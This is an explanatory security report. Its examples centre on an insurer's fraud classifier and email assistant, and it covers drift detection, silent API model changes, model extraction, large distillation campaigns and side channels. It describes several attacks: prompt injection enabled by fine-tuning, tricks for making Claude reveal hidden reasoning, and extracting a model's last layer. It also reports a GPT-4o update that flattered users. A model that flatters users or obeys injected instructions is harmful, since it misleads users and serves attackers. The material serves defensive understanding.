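A new kind of fraud causes concept drift. Suppose a ring buys written-off cars with real hail damage, fits them with the number plates of insured cars and photographs them. The unretouched photos look like those from honest customers. As the ring's share of hail claims grows, a given photo of hail damage becomes more likely to be fraudulent.

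Researchers use the term "concept drift" loosely. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) follows Gama and colleagues in reserving it for a change in the relation between input and answer. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any change in the statistical properties of the data. Most measurements of decay in malware detectors don't separate changes in the relation between input and answer from changes in the inputs alone.

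Drift can also be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026). Storms recur, so the insurer should compare November's photos with those from the previous November as well as October.

### Three ways to detect drift

A two-sample test estimates whether chance could explain the difference between old and new data. The insurer takes one sample of photos from when the classifier worked well and another from recent claims. It reduces each photo to a number, such as its fraud score, and calculates the difference between the two samples' averages. Then it pools the photos, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the difference again, repeating this 1,000 times. If only 4 of the random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, the p-value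 is 0.004 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

An average score can hide changes in the photos themselves. Berruz Chungata and colleagues therefore also tried maximum mean discrepancy, which compares many features at once. A function k gives every pair of items a similarity between 0 and 1, and the squared discrepancy is

average k within the old sample + average k within the new sample − 2 × average k between the samples.

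If both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. Random splits again show how large the result could be by chance.

The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change. The insurer divides the classifier's scores into bins and compares each bin's share now, aᵢ, with its share at release, eᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

| Fraud score | At release | Now | Contribution to PSI |
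|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063, which is below 0.1, a customary level for a first alarm, and well below the 0.2 that *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives as the common industry threshold. But these levels do not account for what each bin means to the business. If the insurer investigates every claim with a high score, its investigators now have 50% more work.

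PSI also ignores sample size. With 100 photos in each sample, a standard significance test (chi-squared) gives the shift in the table a p-value of about 0.2, so it could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each, the test practically rules out chance, but PSI is still 0.063. With large samples, though, even trivial changes become significant. Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply-chain models, in which every test was highly significant but no difference mattered in practice.

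A sequential detector checks for change after each new result instead of comparing two fixed samples. A well-known one is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007. The insurer could feed it a 1 for each claim the classifier got wrong and a 0 for each one it got right.

1. It adds the latest result to a window of recent ones.
2. It tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part.
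3. It compares the error rates of the two parts.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports drift and discards older results.

The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length in advance. In the simplest version, the threshold for parts of n₀ and n₁ results is

√( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) ),

where n is the length of the window and δ limits the probability of a false alarm. With δ at 5% and 100 results in each part, the error rates have to differ by 31 percentage points. With 1,000 in each part, 11 points are enough. A refined version that uses the variance of the results can detect smaller changes.

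### Why the insurer needs labels, and why they come late

PSI and two-sample tests on photos or scores do not use the correct answers, so they cannot detect a change in p(y|x) alone. Suppose 2,000 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly photos show hail damage. If the fraudulent share of those 2,000 rises from 2% to 10% while the mix of photos stays the same, the insurer receives 160 more false claims a month, but PSI is exactly zero.

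Solozobov demonstrated this on 11 years of data from the lender Lending Club, covering 1.37 million loans. Changing the recorded outcomes without touching the borrowers' data had no effect on any of four monitors that worked without labels. This was certain in advance, since none of the monitors used the outcomes, but it shows that a dashboard can show no drift even when outcomes have changed. When Solozobov altered the borrowers' data as well, PSI for individual features rose by as much as 1.84.

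The insurer could watch for indirect signs of drift, such as growing disagreement between two different classifiers or a change in how often handlers overrule the system. But both classifiers may miss the hail ring in the same way, and handlers may not suspect it either. To measure the error rate, the insurer needs the correct answers (labels) for a sample of claims.

Fraud labels typically arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to Solozobov, and consumer credit labels can take 12 to 36 months. An insurer that waited six months for investigations to finish would learn December's error rate in June. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) suggests verifying some outcomes more often than about every 30 days instead of waiting for all of them. The 30-day figure comes from a simulation, so it is a starting point for the insurer's own trials.

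Labels are also selective, because the insurer mostly investigates claims that the classifier flags. If a fraudulent claim passes, the insurer pays it and closes the file as honest. As *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out, detectors such as ADWIN calculate their statistics only from verified cases. The recorded error rate could therefore stay level while the classifier missed more fraud every month. Reviewing a random sample of passed claims corrects this bias and gives the insurer some labels within days.

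### False alarms and delay

Making any alarm rule less prone to false alarms also makes it slower to detect a real change. Suppose the classifier passes 10,000 claims a month, 1% of them fraudulent. Staff review 200 of those claims at random, so they should find about two frauds a month. Then a new kind of fraud triples the rate to 3%. The table compares three rules, assuming reviewers recognise every fraud.

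| Claims reviewed each month | Frauds needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm in the first month after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 7 months | 85% |
| 200 | 6 | 5 years | 56% |
| 1,000 | 20 | More than 20 years | 98% |

Changing the alarm level improves one figure but worsens the other. Reviewing more claims improves both but takes five times as much staff time. Berruz Chungata and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when dividing malware samples into batches. Smaller batches would have let them detect drift sooner but gave noisier results, so they settled on 50 samples per batch.

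The insurer also has to choose what to compare new data with. If the shares in the PSI example moved by one percentage point a month, they would go from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30% in ten months, but each month's PSI against the previous month would be below 0.001 and no alarm would sound. Comparing every month with the release data would detect this drift, but ordinary change then builds up until the alarm is permanently on, as happened to Solozobov's combined score in the later years of the loan data. The insurer can use both comparisons and reset the older reference only after someone has explained the change.

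### How fast detectors decay

Researchers can measure decay only if they test a model on data from after its training period. A random split of old and new examples would train the model on some of the future. *DRMD* (2025) sets out three rules for testing malware detectors in time order:

- all training samples must be older than the test samples
- all test samples must come from the same period
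- the share of malware in the test must match its share in the real world.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested Android malware detectors this way in *LAMDA*, using about a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never retrained them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a model built from decision trees. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 100.

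| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14, months held out of training | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three models declined in much the same way. The last column is the most worrying for a security team because false alarms fell as the detector got worse. Users would have had fewer reasons to complain while it was missing most of the malware.

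These figures are averages over years with very different results, and the standard deviation of F1 is about 28 points in both later periods. The data also breaks the third rule, because Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. That affects F1 more than the share of malware missed, which is calculated from malware alone. On an older dataset, the F1 of a LightGBM model trained on apps from 2012 fell less, from 86 in 2013 to 68 over 2015–18.

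Researchers sometimes condense such results into one figure, the area under time. *DRMD* defines it as the average of the midpoints between successive periods' scores. A detector with yearly F1 scores of 90, then 70, then 50 has midpoints of 80 and 60, so the figure is 70. A buyer should ask for the yearly scores too, because the average doesn't show that the detector's score has fallen to 50.

Retraining recovers much of the accuracy lost to drift. Berruz Chungata and colleagues trained models to distinguish five families of Android malware, two at a time. The best model without retraining averaged 84.2% accuracy, and the best one retrained on every batch averaged 96.7%. When they retrained the same type of model only after a drift alarm, it averaged about 94.9% with roughly 65% fewer retrainings.

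Berruz Chungata and colleagues acknowledge that those accuracies are optimistic because they tuned the models on the test data. Each new batch also came with correct labels, which the insurer would not have for months. The comparison supports retraining after an alarm if the alarm works, but it doesn't show how well an insurer would do with late labels.

### When drift is a security failure

Drift is a security failure when it weakens a control that somebody has a reason to evade, such as the fraud classifier. Criminals can wait until controls are weak, such as after a severe storm, when the insurer has a backlog, its classifier is processing unfamiliar photos, and managers may raise the limit for automatic payments to clear the queue.

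Attackers can also cause drift. Haque and colleagues say malware authors' changing tactics are the most significant cause of concept drift in their field, citing SoumniBot, an Android trojan that disguises the file describing its contents. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools, which lets them see what gets caught. Much of the decay in malware detectors therefore comes from many people working to evade them over many years.

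Fraudsters can produce the same effect without understanding the classifier. Those whose photos pass tend to claim again, while the others change their method or give up. Over time, a growing share of the fraud that reaches the insurer is of the kinds its classifier misses.

A rise in hail photos labelled "honest" could be either drift or poisoning, and the sources of the photos may help to show which. A storm affects unrelated customers and garages across one region over the same few days, whereas planted examples are more likely to share a garage, a bank account or a pattern of appeals. The insurer should keep the new photos out of the training data until someone has checked.

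Conventional threat analysis may overlook drift. In *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) analysed a security monitoring product that includes a language model. None of the three established methods they used (STRIDE, the general OWASP Top 10 for web applications and MITRE ATT&CK) covered model drift, so they had to take that risk from a separate catalogue of AI controls.

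### Models that change behind an API

The insurer runs its photo classifier itself, so it knows when the weights change. It reaches the assistant's language model through a supplier's API, and the supplier can replace the model, compress it or alter the software around it without telling anyone. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that quantization or fine-tuning might inadvertently affect a model's safety.

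In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where an API serves a particular model) from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the probabilities the model gave to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team looked for large shifts in their averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training.

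They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so the figures do not show how many of the changes affected the quality of the answers.

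*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later audit that needed only the text of the replies. The researchers searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens were tied, so that its reply varied from one request to the next. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and make the model give the same token every time. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found a lasting change in eight.

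One of the eight matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An insurer that had tested the first model would have been using the second without changing its own code. The audit covered mostly cheap endpoints, so its rate of about one in seven may not apply to more expensive services.

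Monitoring an API involves the same trade-off between false alarms and delay. If two tokens are equally likely and the monitor takes three samples a day, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times on a quarter of days. The 2026 audit reduced this problem by averaging over several prompts and counting only changes that lasted at least four days. A daily test at the usual 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead accumulates evidence in a form that stays valid however often someone checks it.

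Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) audited three services that claimed to resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check of whether their answers matched the known response patterns of the advertised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions in a medical test correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than through the official API and sometimes higher, in some cases nearly double.

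Such checks are probabilistic, so failing one is evidence of model substitution but not proof. The insurer should buy access directly from the supplier or through a distributor that documents its connection to the supplier. It should also keep monitoring, because a model that passes a check one month could be replaced the next.

### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

The insurer can weaken a language model's safeguards itself by fine-tuning it. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests and its resistance to injected instructions both depend on its weights, and ordinary fine-tuning usually adjusts all of them. Training on one subject can therefore affect behaviour on others. Qi and colleagues put the finding in the title of their 2024 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

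Suppose the insurer fine-tunes the assistant on 5,000 old emails and the handlers' responses. In most of them, a customer asked for something reasonable, such as a change of address, and the handler did it. The examples contain nothing malicious, but they could teach the model to carry out requests in emails, which is the behavior that prompt injection attacks rely on.

The insurer should run the same injection and jailbreak tests before and after fine-tuning and compare the attack success rates. The assistant's scores for letter writing could improve while its security got worse. Fine-tuning also makes the insurer a developer under ETSI's standard, so it must put any model it releases to operators or end-users through a security assessment. A supplier's test results for the original model do not cover the fine-tuned one.

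### Three faulty changes to Claude Code

A supplier can also accidentally make a product worse without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its programming assistant in March and April 2026.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
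| Clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug repeated on every later turn | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, which made the overall decline look inconsistent. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

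The instruction to write briefly had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set, removing lines of the instructions one at a time. It reversed the change immediately. None of the three problems affected the API, so they would have reached an insurer that used the finished product but not one that called the model directly.

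### Pinning, testing, rollback and retraining

Version pinning means requesting one dated version of a model instead of whichever is current. It keeps planned upgrades from affecting the insurer until the insurer has tested them. ETSI recommends that developers help operators assess model changes, for instance by offering versioned APIs, and requires operators to tell end-users before they update a model.

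However, pinning a model's name does not keep everything that affects its answers constant. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's account of a faulty upgrade to its serving software that made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Pinning would not have prevented that, and it might not have prevented Together AI from redirecting a named model. An old version also keeps its weaknesses while attackers get better tools, so the insurer should set a date for reviewing each pin. The insurer could keep the weights unchanged by hosting an open model, but the three open models in Kurakin and colleagues' tests were among the easiest to attack.

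Fixed regression tests can catch some of what pinning misses. Every day, the insurer sends the assistant the same set of emails, including some with injections, and checks its summaries and tool calls. The set has to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. If the assistant has a 90% chance of handling each email correctly, its score on 100 emails typically varies by about three points by chance alone, enough to hide a drop like the one at Anthropic. To reliably detect a fall from 90% to 87% in a single comparison, the insurer would need about 1,800 emails in each run.

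Even a large set of test emails tests only for failures that somebody anticipated. Dishonest providers could also recognise the test emails and send them to the proper model, a trick that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes. Mixing in recent, anonymised emails makes the tests harder to recognise and keeps them relevant as the real correspondence changes. The insurer should also keep the fixed emails, because otherwise it could not tell a worse model from a harder test.

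Rolling back to an earlier version is often the quickest way to repair a faulty update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, and by 27 April it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, then began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

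The insurer can do the same only if it has kept the earlier version or its supplier still offers it. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that operators be able to restore a known good state. The insurer must also record which version handled each claim, because a rollback does not undo decisions the faulty version has already influenced. A rollback also does not correct drift, because the earlier classifier learned from even older claims.

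Retraining addresses drift, but it depends on good new labels. *Trident* describes the usual method for malware, in which experts label selected new samples and developers retrain the detector on them. It calls the method effective but costly and slow. To save money, the insurer may treat every paid claim as honest. If 3% of the claims that the classifier passes are fraudulent and the insurer adds 100,000 passed claims to its training data, 3,000 fraudulent claims will be labeled honest. That is 60 times as many false examples as the fraud ring supplied in the poisoning example, even though nobody planted them. The new classifier would learn to pass the fraud that the old one missed.

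User feedback can cause similar damage. The GPT-4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. ETSI requires organisations to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning.

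Before switching to a retrained classifier, the insurer can run it on live claims without letting it decide any. Solozobov reports that the payment company Adyen runs such "ghost" models alongside its live ones. The insurer should compare the old and new classifiers on recent claims that independent inspections have confirmed as honest or fraudulent, and on older frauds kept out of the training data. The new classifier may catch the hail ring but miss retouched photos that the old one caught. In that case, the insurer could run both and investigate any claim that either one flags, though this would trouble more honest customers.

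## Weaknesses in model APIs

The insurer depends on its supplier's API, but it also runs its own, which partner garages use to reach the photo classifier and the assistant. Suppose a garage sends a photo of a dented door and a claim number, and asks whether the policy covers a new door. The API checks the garage's key (a long secret string that identifies the caller), checks that the garage is allowed to see this claim, and counts the request against a limit. It then passes the request to the serving software, the program that loads and runs a model. The classifier scores the photo, the assistant looks up the policy and writes an answer, and the API returns the results.

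| Step | Ordinary API flaw | Flaw that exists because a model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication (who is calling) | A thief uses the garage's key | The stolen key also gives access to costly computation |
| Authorisation (what the caller may see) | Changing the claim number brings up another garage's claim | The assistant looks up another claim because the question asks it to |
| Rate limiting | A script can guess claim numbers without any limit | A limit on requests doesn't limit the computation behind each one |
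| Serving software | An unpatched flaw exposes the server's memory | A shared cache reveals what other customers have asked |
| Model | None | With enough answers, the caller can build a copy |
| Reply | An error message gives away internal details | Exact scores, delays and packet sizes reveal facts about the model or the prompt |

The flaws in the middle column have established remedies, but the insurer still has to apply them.

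### Permissions and stolen keys

A garage with a valid key may try claim numbers that belong to other garages. If the API checks only the key, it will return those claims. OWASP ranked this flaw first in its 2023 list of API risks, which is separate from its list for language models. Ordinary code has to check every requested claim against the garage's own list. The check must also cover the assistant's policy look-up, or a garage that cannot open a claim directly could ask the assistant for its contents.

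An attacker with a stolen but valid key passes all of these checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers the company links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransom. They stole one target's AI API keys from its software vendors. For about three weeks, an attacker used one of the keys to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In a case like this, the API supplier's records initially point to the key's owner.

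One suspected member of the group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys. If the insurer gave garages an app with a key inside it, anyone who installed the app could extract the key. The app should instead log in to the insurer's server, which keeps the supplier's key and never sends it to the app. Three weeks of misuse would also have been much harder if the keys had expired within hours, worked only from known network addresses and had a spending cap.

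### Exposed and unpatched model servers

An organisation that hosts its own model may expose it without authentication. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from the computer it runs on by default, but a single setting opens it to the network, and it has no built-in password check. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports 175,000 such servers reachable from the internet, nearly a third of them in China. On 48% of them, the model could call tools. A stranger who finds one of these can instruct the model directly, without needing prompt injection.

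The count comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, and other counts differ widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600 public hosts, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found 1,139 in September 2025 with the search engine Shodan. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, repeated that search in April 2026 and found over 25,000, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising the software. These figures cannot be used together to measure growth, but even the lower ones show that the mistake is common. The insurer can check for it by scanning its own addresses from outside its network.

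Exposure matters more when the software has a serious flaw. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed such a flaw in Ollama and named it Bleeding Llama. NewMaxx (2026) reports in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* that Ollama could read past the end of the memory set aside for a model file. With three requests and no password, an attacker could obtain whatever was stored there, including system prompts, API keys and other users' conversations. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity, and Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed.

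Ollama's developers released the fix on 25 February, almost ten weeks before Cyera announced the flaw on 5 May. By then, only organisations that had updated without waiting for a security warning were safe. A flaw like this exposes keys as well as conversations, so anyone who patched late should also replace every key the server held.

### Short requests and long bills

The photo classifier does about the same amount of work on every photo because the software first converts each one to a standard size. A language model's work depends on how much it reads and writes, and each token it produces takes another pass through the model. A one-line puzzle can therefore make it generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer.

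An agent can use even more computation, because it rereads its context after every tool call. Suppose a garage asks the assistant to compare a repair with every similar job it has done, and the assistant makes 40 look-ups. The context starts at 5,000 tokens and each result adds 2,000. Over 40 rounds, the model reads

40 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 1,760,000 tokens.

At Claude Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, that single question costs $17.60, plus the charge for the model's output. Suppliers often charge less for text the model has read before, so the real bill could be much lower.

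A limit of one request a minute would still allow 1,440 such questions a day, costing about $25,000. If the insurer also stopped the assistant after ten look-ups, each question would cost $1.40, or about $2,000 a day at most. Cutting the look-ups to a quarter reduces the cost to less than a tenth because the later rounds are the longest. The insurer should therefore cap tool calls, output length and daily spending for each garage, as well as the number of requests.

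If the insurer hosts the model itself, the problem is delay instead. A few very long requests can fill the server's memory and keep every other garage waiting. Caps help here too, but they also cut off some legitimate questions, so a garage with a complicated claim needs a way to reach a person when the assistant stops early.

### Copying a simple model exactly

Some models are so simple that a customer can work out every weight from a few answers. Suppose the API also returns the probability that a claim needs an inspection, and calculates it with logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. The conversion is reversible:

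ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

The caller knows the features x and the probability p, so each query gives one linear equation. The unknowns are the d weights and b, so the caller can solve for all of them with d + 1 queries if the equations are independent (none follows from the others). Tramèr and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) and demonstrated model extraction on commercial services.

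For example, the features might be the claim's value in thousands of pounds, the car's age in years and the number of earlier claims.

| Query (value, age, earlier claims) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 | b = −2.0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | Weight for value = 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1301 | −1.9 | Weight for age = 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.2689 | −1.0 | Weight for earlier claims = 1.0 |

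An attacker can work out the model from any four ordinary claims whose equations are independent. A garage could therefore do it through its normal business, and monitoring would find nothing. It would not need to send an odd query that the insurer might notice, such as a claim worth nothing on a brand-new car.

Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages hardly helps. The same four queries would then give weights of about 0.48, 0.09 and 1.00. Returning only "inspect" or "don't inspect" works better, because each answer no longer gives the caller an equation. The caller can still take one claim on each side of the boundary and repeatedly test the midpoint, which narrows the boundary's position to about a millionth of the starting distance in 20 queries. If the features can take any value, d such points in general position determine the boundary for a model with d features. With 30 features,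 the attack takes about 600 queries instead of 31, and it recovers the decisions but not the probabilities.

### The last layer of a commercial language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, applied a related idea to language models. A language model chooses each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Its last layer computes the scores by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by a large matrix. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only h independent ways. Someone who collects more than h complete lists of scores can therefore find h by counting how many lists are independent. The lists also reveal the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

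The APIs returned scores for only the few highest-scoring tokens, but customers could add a bias to any token they chose. By pushing one token after another to the top, the team recovered the scores for all of them. For under $20, it extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and confirmed that h was 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. It also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that the queries needed to extract the full matrix would cost less than $2,000.

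OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs, and OpenAI stopped customers from combining biases and scores in the way the attack required. The result is now mainly of historical interest. The team recovered one layer out of dozens, and the method doesn't extend to the others. But the attack showed that an API can expose exact facts about a model through features that seem harmless on their own.

### Distillation on a large scale

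Distillation lets a developer benefit from a model's answers without having its exact weights. The developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on them. A garage could copy the insurer's classifier this way by sending it photos, saving the results and training its own classifier on the photo-result pairs. The copy would make some mistakes the original doesn't, but the garage could use it to test altered photos in private.

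Distilling a language model takes little data when the aim is narrow. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A single account limited to 100 requests a day could collect 5,000 answers in 50 days.

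The campaigns that American companies complain about are far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave these figures for five of them.

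| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The counts do not show how many exchanges became training data. Moonshot, for instance, passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges. An insurer using Kimi whose requests were passed on would have unknowingly sent claimants' details to another company's model.

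Much of the effort went into obtaining Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes before an answer. These steps are more useful for training than the answer alone, and Anthropic doesn't normally return them in full. One developer tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the hidden reasoning so that a conversation can continue, and Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to turn this reference back into text in a new session. Anthropic has since restricted changes to the context that comes before the reasoning.

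The US government made a broader accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development.

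### The case that distillation is lawful

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) rejected the accusation as groundless and called distillation "a common practice", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. In July, it had argued that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It also pointed out that some Chinese models had come out very close to their American rivals.

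Both sides largely agree about distillation itself. NSA, CISA and FBI call it legitimate and useful in research, Anthropic notes that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Reuters says it is not illegal. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree and that AI companies generally do this to each other.

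Sokhansanj also argues that distillation is not theft under American law. Copyright doesn't protect text that a model wrote without enough human authorship, and answers available to anyone with an account are hard to call trade secrets. Breaking a supplier's terms of use is a breach of contract but usually not a computer crime, although using false identities to regain access after a ban might be one. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that legality depends on how the developer gained access and on what contracts and statutes allow.

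Two of Sokhansanj's points now look weaker. In July he wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning, which he accepted would change the trade-secret argument. Anthropic's September account describes distillers obtaining it. He also doubted how much distillation matters, because DeepSeek had strong models but accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges in the February figures. Anthropic later attributed 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek over two weeks.

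Sources disagree on how much the campaigns helped. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Counting the exchanges can't settle the question, because it doesn't show how the resulting model would have performed without them.

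The legal argument is useful for a baseline because the conduct most likely to be unlawful, fraudulent access with fake accounts and stolen cards, is also what an API owner can hope to detect. The insurer should also read its own contract before training a small in-house model on the assistant's answers, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

### What timing and packet sizes reveal

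An outsider with no account or key can sometimes learn about a request through a side channel, which is information that leaks through a system's behavior rather than its answers.

Response time is the simplest example. Suppose the insurer's API replies "received" to every photo, but takes 0.3 seconds for photos that pass and two seconds for those it sends to a stricter check. A garage can then tell which photos the classifier flagged. The insurer can close this channel by replying at once and running the checks afterwards.

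Shared caches create another timing difference. To save computation, a supplier may store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. If the cache serves all customers, someone can send a guess and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) detected caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The attacker must guess the text exactly from its first word, so standard letters and forms are more at risk than a claimant's own account of an accident. A separate cache for each customer removes the leak but requires more computation.

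Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. Many assistants send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it, so someone watching the network sees packets whose sizes and timing depend on the words. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether this pattern reveals the subject of a prompt. They trained classifiers to distinguish questions about money laundering from unrelated ones, using only the encrypted traffic from 28 language models.

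The classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly on many of the models. The researchers also considered a harder case, in which only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target subject. For many models, a classifier set so that it flagged only conversations on that subject still caught 5% to 20% of them. This is worrying for anyone whose internet provider or government might be watching, though the attacker must choose the subject in advance and does not recover the words.

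McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting extra packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. An easier option for the insurer is to have the assistant send each answer in one piece, since its handlers rarely need to watch a summary appear word by word. An observer would then see only the total length and the delay.

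### Why many accounts defeat a per-account limit

Rate limits, which ETSI suggests for APIs open to outsiders, restrict how many requests an account can make in a given time. They slow down password guessing, model extraction and searches for photos that fool the model. They also limit the damage from accidents, such as a garage's script getting stuck in a loop. But an attacker with N accounts can make N times as many requests.

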